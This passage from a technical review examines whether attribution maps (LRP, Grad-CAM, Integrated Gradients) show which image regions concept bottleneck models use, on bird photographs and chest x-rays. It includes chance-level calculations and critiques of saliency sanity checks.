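| Joint without sigmoid | no | 96.12% | 78.75% |
| Joint with sigmoid | yes | 94.87% | 75.35% |

The independent and sequential models share one concept predictor, so there are three predictors to examine. All three are about as accurate as Koh and colleagues' predictors, so poor concept accuracy can't explain diffuse maps.

To trace a concept back to the pixels, Furby and colleagues used LRP-0 for the three fully connected layers, the epsilon rule for the next six convolutional layers, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for the seven closest to the image. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby explains that using a single rule for every layer gave similar maps whichever concept he chose.

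The mixture can still produce negative scores, because LRP-0 and the epsilon rule can give neurons in the upper layers negative relevance. In the lowest seven layers, the alpha-beta rule passes this relevance down with its sign unchanged, but only to inputs that raised a neuron's value. The blue areas of these maps therefore mark pixels that activated a neuron which counted against the concept, but not pixels that counted against it by suppressing a neuron in these layers.

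### Maps that cover the bird and peak at the eye

In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, all three predictors correctly identified a brown crown, pointed wings, a brown back, an all-purpose bill and a solid breast. Each concept describes a different part of the bird, but the maps generally did not highlight the matching part. Furby and colleagues report that relevance was spread over the whole bird for every training method, which agrees with the IG maps of Margeloiu and colleagues.

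The strongest scores, positive or negative, were often at the eye, although the eye is the intended feature of only one of the 112 concepts, "black eye". The face may help identify the species, and knowing the species is enough to predict every class-level concept. However, the eye is also a small spot of high contrast, and the maps alone cannot show whether a prediction would change if the eye looked different.

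Maps for different concepts were often nearly identical. In the predictor shared by the independent and sequential models, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had similar maps and similar predicted values (0.9973 and 0.9980). Furby and colleagues saw the same pattern in other pairs of concepts with similar values. On this dataset, similar values mostly mean that both concepts are present, because a confident predictor gives nearly every present concept a value close to 1. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models probably use the same input features to predict different concepts.

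The attribution method could also have caused some of the similarity, since half of the convolutional layers use the rule that Furby found to blur concepts together most. His later results with playing cards make it less likely that the method explains all of it. When the training images combined the cards in many different ways, a similar mixture of rules produced distinct maps that highlighted the correct card. Such a mixture can therefore separate concepts when the predictor does.

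Some pairs of maps had opposite signs in the same areas. On a photograph of an elegant tern, one joint model correctly predicted "white underparts" as present and "spotted wing" as absent, and the areas that were positive for the first concept tended to be negative for the second. A predictor that used the same features for both concepts but gave them opposite weights would produce this pattern.

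The tern also shows how a single map can mislead. In the joint model with a sigmoid, the map for "dagger-shaped bill" appeared to match the bill, but the same features were also relevant to other concepts in the same photograph. A researcher has to compare a concept's map with the maps of unrelated concepts to judge whether the predictor has linked the concept to the correct part of the bird.

One observation does not depend on LRP. The predictors correctly marked "bill shorter than head" as present in a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow whose bill is not visible. They must have relied on something else in the image or on how common the concept is. Many songbirds have short bills, so predicting a short bill would often be right, and one photograph cannot show how much the rest of the bird contributed.

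### The distance pointing game

Example maps are open to selection, so Furby and colleagues also wanted a number for the whole dataset. They adapted the *pointing game* (Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which takes the strongest point of each map and counts how often it falls inside the correct region. CUB has no outlines or boxes for the parts of a bird, only one labelled point for each part. Furby and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the strongest point $p_n$ of map $n$ to the labelled point $t_n$ and averaged it over $N$ maps:

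$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n - t_n \rVert$$

They calculated this *distance pointing game* for the independent model on validation photographs, whereas the maps of Margeloiu and colleagues covered only training images. They compared LRP with plain gradients and with IG averaged over 25 noisy copies of each image, as in SmoothGrad.

With LRP, the strongest point was on average about 100 pixels from the labelled part, in 299 × 299 pixel images. Plain gradients did about as well. For most parts, the average distance with IG was about a third greater, which would be roughly 130 pixels. Even a perfect map would not have an average distance of zero, because the strongest point could be anywhere on a part such as the wing, and the label marks only one spot. But Furby and colleagues note that a point 100 pixels away may well be outside the part.

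These distances need a chance level for comparison, which the paper does not provide. A simple calculation shows that a pixel chosen at random from a square of side 299 lies on average 114 pixels from the centre:

$$299 \times \frac{\sqrt{2} + \ln(1 + \sqrt{2})}{6} \approx 114$$

The chance level is higher for a part away from the centre. The table compares the measured distances with this chance level and two others, also calculated.

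| How the point is chosen | Average distance from the part, in pixels |
|---|---|
| Strongest point of the LRP or plain gradient map (measured) | about 100 |
| Strongest point of the IG map (measured) | roughly 130 |
| Random pixel, part at the centre of the image (calculated) | 114 |
| Random pixel, part 75 pixels from the centre (calculated) | about 131 |
| Random point on a round "bird" 200 pixels across, part anywhere on it (calculated) | about 91 |

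LRP does somewhat better than a random pixel but no better than a random point on the imaginary round bird, so a map that highlighted the bird regardless of the concept could score about as well. A fair comparison would use the outlines of real birds, which differ in size and shape. Still, an average of 100 pixels gives little reason to think that the maps locate individual parts, and it fits the spread that Furby and colleagues saw in their examples.

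The study also reports the average of the shortest 10% of distances, to remove noisy maps, and the methods rank in the same order. This average is hard to interpret because selecting the shortest distances favours pixels that are close to the part by chance. Even if the pixels were chosen at random and the part was at the centre of the image, the shortest tenth of distances would average only about 36 pixels.

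The distance depends on both the predictor and the attribution method, so the higher distance for IG does not mean that IG represents the predictor less accurately. If the predictor used the eye to predict wing colour, an accurate map would peak at the eye and score worse than an inaccurate map that peaked at the wing. The distance can rank methods by accuracy only if the predictor is known to use the right part.

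The comparison also relies on only the strongest pixel in each map. IG scores individual pixels, and one stray high score can put the strongest pixel far from the correct part even if most of the total score lies on that part. Furby and colleagues suggest that LRP does better because it groups relevance into regions and filters out such noise. That would not explain why plain gradients, which are usually noisy too, matched LRP on this measure.

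### From the species back to the concepts

Furby and colleagues also applied LRP to the label predictor, using LRP-0, to find which concepts led to a species prediction. In the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid, only concepts predicted as present received positive relevance, which they consider closer to human reasoning. In the sequential model and the joint model without a sigmoid, absent concepts often had positive relevance and present ones negative relevance. They suggest that these two models rely on the absence of concepts, but do not determine why.

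The way LRP-0 calculates relevance may explain much of this contrast. In a single linear layer, a concept's relevance is proportional to its weight times its value. With a sigmoid, an absent concept has a value near 0, so its relevance is also near 0 whatever its weight. The map therefore cannot show whether the model would react if the concept were present. For example, a strong negative weight on "blue crown" could rule out a species for every bird with a blue crown, but the map of a bird without one would not show this weight.

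Without a sigmoid, the signs can flip. Suppose that a species score depends on a present concept with the value 3 and an absent one with the value −8, both with a weight of 1. The score is −5. If LRP starts from the score itself, as Bach and colleagues define it, the relevances are 3 and −8, which correctly shows that the present concept raised the score. If it starts from 1 instead, they become

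$$\frac{3}{-5} \times 1 = -0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-8}{-5} \times 1 = 1.6,$$

which is the reversed pattern. For a Baltimore oriole, the concept relevances in the appendix add up to about 1 in both the independent and the sequential model, which suggests that the calculation did start from 1. The reversal could then be an effect of the starting value in cases where the species score is negative, and not a sign that the model reasons from absent concepts.

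Furby later added a fifth bird model, with sequential training and a sigmoid, and its relevance went mostly to concepts that were present. The original sequential model, which had no sigmoid, had shown the reverse, which suggests that the missing sigmoid caused the reversal rather than the training method. He also measured the overlap between the concepts that were truly present and those whose relevance was at least 10% of the highest, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. With a sigmoid, the overlap was 0.85 for independent, 0.84 for sequential and 0.78 for joint training. Without one, it was 0.10 for sequential and 0.25 for joint training. A flip in the sign of the relevance would by itself lower the overlap this much, because the measure counts only concepts with positive relevance.

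Furby and colleagues also express each concept's part in a prediction as a percentage. For the oriole in the independent model, the largest shares in their appendix are 6.9% for yellow underparts, 6.6% for a striped wing and 6.3% for a multi-coloured tail. (The main text names white upperparts as the largest contributor, but the appendix lists that concept as absent, with 0%.) Of the 38 concepts that have a share, 14 were predicted as absent and have relevance that rounds to zero. These 14 have shares because the formula, which Furby gives in his thesis, divides each relevance by the concept's value before computing the shares. In a linear layer, this division cancels the value and leaves a number proportional to the weight. The percentages therefore show how heavily the label predictor weights a concept for that species, not how much the concept contributed to the prediction for this bird.

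## Chest X-rays compared with radiologists' outlines

The bird photographs in CUB have class-level labels, and each body part is marked with a single point. Researchers therefore cannot use CUB to test whether instance-level labels would help, or to measure how much of a saliency map lies on the correct part. In their 2024 study, Furby and colleagues also trained CBMs on chest x-rays, which have instance-level labels. Radiologists had outlined findings on some of these x-rays, so Furby and colleagues could compare the saliency maps with the outlines pixel by pixel.

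### CheXpert and its class-level versions

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays from Stanford Hospital. Each has 14 labels: 12 pathologies such as "edema" (here, fluid in the lungs), "support devices" such as pacemakers, and "no findings". Furby and colleagues used the first 13 as concepts and "no findings" as the label for $f$ to predict.

A program extracted the training labels from radiology reports. Furby and colleagues changed every uncertain label to "present" and every missing one to "absent", so some labels are wrong. For example, if a report mentions possible pneumonia, the label is "present" even when the patient did not have it. The evaluation labels are more reliable because three radiologists labelled the 234 validation images and eight labelled the 668 test images.

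Furby and colleagues also made three class-level versions of the dataset to imitate the bird labels, using the most common combinations of three, four and five present concepts. The three-concept version has 44,974 images and uses lung opacity (a whitish area in the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and support devices. The four-concept version has 21,760 images and adds edema. The five-concept version has 636 images and instead adds consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to the original three.

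"No findings" is either true or false, so class-level labels allow only two concept vectors in each version. In the three-concept version, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices are therefore always labelled as all present or all absent. As with the Two and Four of Hearts, $g$ cannot learn to distinguish them from these labels alone. This case is much more extreme than CUB, which has up to 200 concept vectors.

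### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

For the x-rays, $g$ was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs. Furby and colleagues examined it mainly with Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced both methods in *Grad-CAM* (2017).

Grad-CAM scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of *feature maps*, coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly a pattern occurs in one part of the image. For an x-ray of 512 × 512 pixels, DenseNet-121 produces grids of 16 × 16 cells, so one cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(u, v)$, $Z$ the number of cells, and $F$ the output for one concept before the sigmoid. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of $F$ over its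 cells, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The maximum removes cells that count against the concept, so the map $M$ shows only support for it.

In DenseNet-121 these weights have a simple form. After the last convolutional layer, the standard network averages each feature map and combines the averages linearly, with a weight $w_k$ for each map and a constant $b$:

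$$F = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The cell scores therefore add up to $F - b$ before the maximum is taken. All 13 concepts use the same feature maps, so two concepts can have different Grad-CAM maps only if their weights $w_k$ differ.

Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail through *guided backpropagation*, which passes gradients back to the pixels as a plain gradient map does, but also discards negative gradients at every neuron of the form $\max(0, z)$. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges $M$ to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The coarse map $M$ therefore determines the region, while guided backpropagation determines the detail and sign within it.

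Furby and colleagues chose this approach because *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) reported that Grad-CAM methods agreed more closely than others with radiologists' outlines on CheXpert. Choosing the method on this basis probably raises the agreement that Furby and colleagues then measured, whether or not the maps represent the model more accurately. Another weakness of Guided Grad-CAM is that its maps change little when a network's upper layers are randomised.

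### Distinct maps and shared maps

With instance-level labels, the maps differed clearly between concepts. On one x-ray, the maps for "atelectasis" and "pleural effusion" lay mostly within the radiologists' outlines, and the map for "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) covered part of the heart's outline. The map for "support devices" missed its outline entirely, and the model wrongly predicted that no device was present. The sequential and joint models gave similar results.

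Furby and colleagues also made maps with Grad-CAM alone and with two versions of Integrated Gradients. These maps were noisier, especially those from Integrated Gradients, and for a number of concepts they fell outside the outlines. They still varied from one concept to another, so that variation does not depend on Guided Grad-CAM.

With class-level labels, the maps highlighted similar areas for every concept. The predicted values were also almost the same. One sequential model predicted 0.867 for lung opacity, 0.864 for pleural effusion and 0.868 for support devices.

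The way DenseNet-121 calculates its outputs helps explain this. If two concepts have the same true value on every image, training pushes their weights $w_k$ towards the same predictions, and similar weights give similar maps. In effect, the concept predictor has learned to detect whether an x-ray has findings, and it uses that result for all three concepts.

The comparison supports Furby and colleagues' view that concepts need to occur in varied combinations. However, it does not isolate the effect of class-level labels, because the class-level versions also have far fewer images and only one combination of present concepts each. A dataset with many classes could have class-level labels and still contain enough combinations to separate the concepts.

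### Up to 40% inside the outlines

Furby and colleagues measured localisation over many images by calculating the share of positive relevance in each map that fell inside the outline for its concept. For instance-level models, the highest average share was just under 40%. In his thesis, Furby gives the corresponding figure for class-level models as 20% to 30%.

More than half of the positive relevance therefore lay outside the outlines, even in the best case. How poor this result is depends on the size of the outlines. If a map spread its scores evenly over an x-ray, the share inside the outline would equal the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which is the chance level. A share of 40% would be four times the chance level for an outline that covers 10% of the image, but only slightly above it for one that covers 35%. Furby and colleagues do not report the chance level. The class-level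 maps give a rough substitute, because they hardly depend on the concept and still reach shares of 20% to 30%.

For some concepts, including lung opacity, the class-level models even had a higher share of their relevance inside the outline than the instance-level ones. Suppose that a class-level model produces the same map for every concept, with 50% of its relevance inside the outline for lung opacity, 15% inside the one for pleural effusion and 5% inside the one for a pacemaker. An instance-level model with separate maps might reach 35% for each. The class-level model then scores higher on lung opacity only because its one map happens to overlap that outline. Furby and colleagues give the same explanation. A high share for one concept is therefore not enough to show that a model localises it, and readers also need to check the shares for the other concepts or the maps themselves.

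The sign of the relevance is also uninformative for the x-rays. The shares of positive and negative relevance inside the outlines were almost equal, so Furby and colleagues left out the negative shares. Furby explains that Guided Grad-CAM scores individual pixels and often gives neighboring pixels scores of opposite sign. The measure therefore shows where the map is active, but not whether the outlined area raised or lowered the prediction.

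### Concepts that the models cannot predict

A saliency map is most informative when the model can predict the concept. Concept accuracy was about 95% to 97% on the bird photographs, but on instance-level CheXpert it was only 75.8% for sequential training and 74.7% for joint training. As with the bird concepts, a model that always answered "absent" would score well. On an image with three of the 13 concepts present, it would get ten right, or 77%.

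The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random x-ray with the finding gets a higher predicted value than a random x-ray without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for some of the concepts in the models that Furby and colleagues used for their maps.

| Concept | Sequential model | Joint model |
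|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Edema | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central chest) | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Lung lesion | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Support devices | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Several other concepts also scored below 0.5. For "lung lesion", the sequential model ranked x-rays no better than chance. Because the model does not detect lesions, its map cannot show whether it detects them from the intended feature, regardless of whether the map covers the lesion.

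For support devices, the joint model's AUC of 0.19 means that it usually gave higher values to x-rays without a device than to x-rays with one. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.81, so the model must have picked up something related to devices, but with the wrong sign. One possible cause is a mismatch between the training and test labels. Furby and colleagues suggest that the map missed the device in their example because the device was hard to spot, but one difficult image cannot explain a reversed ranking across the test set.

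Cardiomegaly and lung opacity are better tests of localisation because the models predict both well. The map for cardiomegaly covered only part of the heart's outline, but this may be reasonable, because the pixels needed to recognise a finding are not always the ones inside its outline. A radiologist judges the heart's size by its width relative to the chest, so the edges of the heart may matter more than its middle, and the edges of the chest, which are outside the outline, also matter.

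The joint class-level models had an AUC of 1.0 for every concept present in their data, but their maps barely differed between concepts. The models only had to separate x-rays with findings from those without. Their average concept accuracy was still only 56% to 62%. Accuracy can be this low when AUC is 1.0 because accuracy covers all 13 concepts and depends on a threshold of 0.5, whereas AUC uses no fixed threshold and is undefined for concepts that never occur.

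### How closely saliency maps match radiologists

The outlines come from the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, who tested seven saliency methods on ordinary x-ray classifiers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently marked the same findings to show how well a person would do. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests multimodal language models on the same data, the reference outlines cover ten findings, so at least three of the 13 concepts have none. One measure, the *hit rate*, is how often the strongest point of the saliency map lies inside the outline, as in the original pointing game. For radiologists, it uses the point they consider most representative.

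Saporta and colleagues found that the saliency maps were less accurate than the radiologists. Harvard Medical School's account of the study, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, concludes that the maps may not be ready for clinical use.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives more recent figures for Grad-CAM. It covers both DenseNet-121, which Furby and colleagues used, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and has no stack of convolutional layers. The test images came from CheXpert, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two hospitals in Vietnam (VinDr-CXR).

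| Test findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, findings also marked by radiologists (520) | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| CheXpert, all outlined findings (827) | 54.1% | 36.8% | not measured |
| NIH (191) | 48.7% | 18.8% | not measured |
| VinDr-CXR (1,243) | 32.7% | 22.4% | not measured |

DenseNet-121 missed the outline on more than four in ten of the 520 findings, and radiologists missed it on about one in nine. These rates are not directly comparable with the 40% share, because a map can have its strongest point inside an outline and most of its relevance outside. But they show that poor localisation on x-rays is not specific to CBMs. When a CBM's map misses the outline, the problem may therefore lie with Grad-CAM or the underlying network rather than the concept bottleneck.

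The hit rate also depends heavily on the finding. For cardiomegaly, DenseNet-121 reached 96.4% on the NIH images. The heart is large and in nearly the same place in every x-ray, so even a map that always peaked there would have a high hit rate.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested this kind of baseline for pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung. It averaged the outlines from other patients into one map and used that map for every x-ray. It scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the outlined pixels receive the highest values. The fixed map scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the saliency methods. The best saliency method scored 0.224, and a network trained directly on outlines scored 0.404. The same baseline for the CheXpert concepts would show how much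 of the 40% share comes from typical anatomy.

These differences in localisation do not show up in classification performance. *MedicalPatchNet*, a classifier that works on patches of the x-ray so that each patch's contribution is visible, had an average AUC of 0.907 on the ten outlined findings, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

*RadPRISM* (2026) also uses the outlines to test a newer concept-based model, which learns concepts from structured radiology reports. It tests localisation only for six findings that each match exactly one of the model's concepts, including cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and lung lesion. It excludes support devices because the model divides them into six concepts, such as feeding tubes, chest drains and pacemakers. CheXpert gives all these devices one label, although they look different and lie in different parts of the chest, so the intended features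 of "support devices" vary much more from image to image than those of "cardiomegaly".

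## What attribution maps can and cannot show

The case against the bird models depends on inferring which parts of an image the network uses from where the attribution scores fall. Because the scores for "wing pattern" are spread all over the bird, the argument is that the concept predictor must be getting the wing pattern from somewhere other than the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues argued this from Integrated Gradients (IG) maps, and Furby and colleagues later made the same argument from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) maps.

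The inference can fail in two ways. The map may misrepresent the network, for instance if the attribution method would highlight the whole bird regardless of what the network had learned. Or the map may be accurate and the concept prediction still sound, because judging a wing's colour sometimes requires information from outside the wing. Researchers have raised objections of both kinds since 2018. Most concern ordinary classifiers and apply to CBMs to different degrees.

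### Maps of networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that a saliency map should change when the network's weights are randomised. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same after randomisation cannot explain what the network had learned.

They tested this in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer to the input layer, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. They used an Inception-v3 for photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

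| Method | Maps after randomising the upper layers | Where researchers have used it on CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Change | Birds |
| Grad-CAM | Change | X-rays |
| Integrated Gradients | Look similar, but the signed scores no longer correlate | Birds and x-rays |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly change | X-rays |

The result for IG matters most for the bird studies. One of the test photographs shows a junco, a small songbird, and its shape is still recognisable in the IG map after several blocks of the network have been randomised. This happens because IG multiplies an averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the photograph shows through even if the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the images recognisable. An IG map would therefore be expected to show the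 shape of a bird even if the network had learned nothing about wings, so the shape alone is not evidence of what the predictor uses.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high if they ignored the scores' signs, but dropped to about zero if they kept them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the test and also reports correlations near zero as soon as the last layer is random. So IG does respond to what the network has learned, but a reader who looks only at where a map is bright will miss this.

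Attribution maps for convolutional networks also tend to highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has a single layer and one random 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring neurons are active. In a uniform area these neurons are all in the same state, so the gradient changes only where the image changes. Some of the resulting maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. A bird's eye is a small dark disc with a sharp rim, so a similar effect may partly explain why so many of the LRP maps peaked there, although Adebayo and colleagues did not test the LRP rules from the bird study.

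For the x-rays, the test raises a doubt about Guided Grad-CAM, the main method of that study. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept these maps identical even after the early layers became random, so the original figures overstate the problem. But in their own runs, guided backpropagation still gave the same map when only the last layer was random. The 13 x-ray concepts share every layer except the last, so the guided part of the map must be nearly the same for all of them. Any difference between two concepts then has to come from the coarse Grad-CAM map, which is multiplied by the guided part. Grad-CAM passes the test, so the clear differences between "atelectasis" and "cardiomegaly" on instance-level x-rays remain informative, but the fine detail within each highlighted region is not.

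### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the model changes. They deny that a bigger change means a better method. (Several of them are also among the inventors of LRP, which often does badly in these tests.)

They tested maps on 1,000 photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each, one after another, with blurred copies. If the class score falls quickly, the map had found pixels that mattered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than them on the randomisation tests.

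One cause is noise. Researchers often compare maps by their structural similarity (SSIM), which depends on how the scores in matching patches vary together. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have almost no covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that this is about as low as the expected value can go when the covariance is not negative. An attribution method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, so they score better than they should. There is a hint of this in the 2018 results. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, Grad-CAM's smooth maps were as similar before and after as those of the two failing methods.

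The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers as they were. If these layers do not respond to a patch of sky, nothing above them can respond to it either, and an accurate map should leave the sky blank before and after. Regions with strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues calculate the chance that a weakly active group of neurons contributes as much to the next neuron as a strongly active group when the weights are random. For two groups of equal size, with activations at least ten times stronger in one of them, their formula gives at most

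$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03.$$

So strongly active regions of a photograph will usually dominate the map whether the top layers are trained or random.

This also applies to CBMs, though Binder and colleagues do not discuss it. The 112 bird concepts share all layers but the last, so comparing the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" amounts to changing only the last layer of a network. Some similarity between the maps is therefore normal even when the attribution method is accurate. But a trained last layer, unlike a random one, can put its weight on features that respond only to crowns or only to wings, and the maps would then be distinct.

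Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used only as a pass-or-fail check. They concede that their preferred alternative is imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is an unusual input and different ways of altering a photograph give different results.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection to the test, which is that its outcome depends on the task. It combines several objects in one image and lets only one of them determine the label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps were easy to distinguish from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, such as a photograph of a bird, a map that outlines the object looks right regardless of how it was produced.

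### LRP rules that give every output the same map

Sixt and colleagues show that LRP's alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which keeps only positive contributions, tends towards the same map for every output of the network. Furby and colleagues used this rule for the birds, which might explain why their maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike.

The rule divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons below it, and all the shares are positive or zero. One can write the shares for layer $l$ as a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries. If $R$ is the relevance at the top of the network, the relevance at the pixels is

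$$R_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, R.$$

Each multiplication mixes the columns of the product so far using positive weights. Each mixture lies between the columns it combines, so the columns move closer together with every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, in which every column is a multiple of the vector $c$. In the limit, $R_{\text{pixels}} = c\,(\gamma^\top R)$. Since $\gamma^\top R$ is a number, the choice of output can change the overall strength and sign of the map but not its pattern.

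A calculation with two neurons per layer shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that in every layer the left neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the right neuron passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. One output's relevance starts entirely on the top-left neuron, and another's starts entirely on the top-right.

| Layers passed | Share on the left neuron, first output | Share on the left neuron, second output |
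|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.5715 | 0.5713 |

After seven layers, nobody could tell from the relevance which output it started from. Negative shares can prevent this, so LRP-0 doesn't have the problem. IG, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM don't have it either.

Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also fed two random relevance vectors into an upper layer and compared the results in lower layers. For nearly every method with modified rules, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ (in the notation used here for the bird study) also converged. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed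 for so long partly because nobody knows the correct map, so it is easy to attribute a strange map to the network rather than the method.

This is very close to the criticism of the bird studies. However, Furby and colleagues used the positive-only rule just in the seven convolutional layers nearest the image, and used the epsilon rule and LRP-0 in the layers above. Sixt and colleagues tested a related mixture, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in all the convolutional ones. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change the resulting maps, but mainly in how strong they were in different places. The detail within each place stayed the same.

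The structure of VGG-16 determines how large a "place" is. A neuron in the seventh convolutional layer receives input from a patch of at most 40 × 40 pixels, so LRP can send that neuron's relevance only to those pixels. The positive-only rule can therefore make the texture of a map the same for every concept within patches of this size, but it cannot carry relevance from a wing to a head 100 pixels away in the bird photographs, which were 299 pixels wide. The layers above determine how much relevance each patch receives, and the rules used there do not force these amounts to be similar for different concepts.

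So convergence probably explains some of the similarity between the bird maps, but not why relevance is spread over the whole bird. It is also a second possible explanation for the opposite signs in the elegant tern's maps for "white underparts" and "spotted wing". Two concepts that relied on different features would also produce this pattern if they drew on roughly the same patches and their relevance had opposite signs when it reached the lower layers.

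The upper layers could also make the maps for different concepts more similar. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule behave much like activation times gradient, so patches with strong activations tend to receive high scores for many concepts. Binder and colleagues describe this effect, which would affect the whole bird.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps differently. It argues that modified backpropagation reveals which input information the network used, and that researchers were wrong to treat the result as a score for each pixel. On this view, a whole-bird map for "pointed wings" would still suggest that the network used information from the whole bird to make the prediction. But the brightest point, on which the distance pointing game depends, would have no special meaning.

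### An impossibility theorem for Integrated Gradients

The objections so far concern particular methods and rules, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every attribution method that is both complete and *linear*. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, another popular method. Pang Wei Koh, who introduced CBMs in their present form, is a coauthor of the paper.

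The theorem is about a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. For example, the user may want to decide whether small changes in one pixel affect the output or not. Let *specificity* be the probability of a correct decision for a model that is unaffected, and *sensitivity* the probability of a correct decision for a model that is affected, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Someone who always answers "affected" gets 0 and 1. All such guesses give a sum of 1, and the theorem states that no way of reading the scores does better:

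$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

It has two conditions. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. For example, a black baseline is outside that range if the user is asking about slightly dimming a bright pixel. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

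The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Four models with a single-pixel input illustrate the idea. The pixel has brightness $z = 1$ in the photograph and $z = 0$ in the baseline.

| Output of the model | IG score | Change in output when $z$ falls from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9\,z$ | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| $0.9\,\min(1, 2z)$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| $0.9\,\lvert 2z - 1 \rvert$ | 0 | −0.18 |
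| $0.9$ | 0 | 0 |

A model with a score of 0.9 may or may not react to the change, and the same is true of a model with a score of 0. The model that reacts most has a score of 0. With one pixel, integrated gradients (IG) depends only on the model's output at the two ends of the path, so the model's behaviour near the photograph can vary without changing the score.

Given this theorem, a positive IG score on the tail does not imply that a slight change to the tail would raise or lower the CBM's predicted probability of "black wing". A non-zero score can still be read as showing that the output depends on the pixel somewhere between the baseline and the photograph. In the second row of the table, the output does change with $z$, but only further from the photograph.

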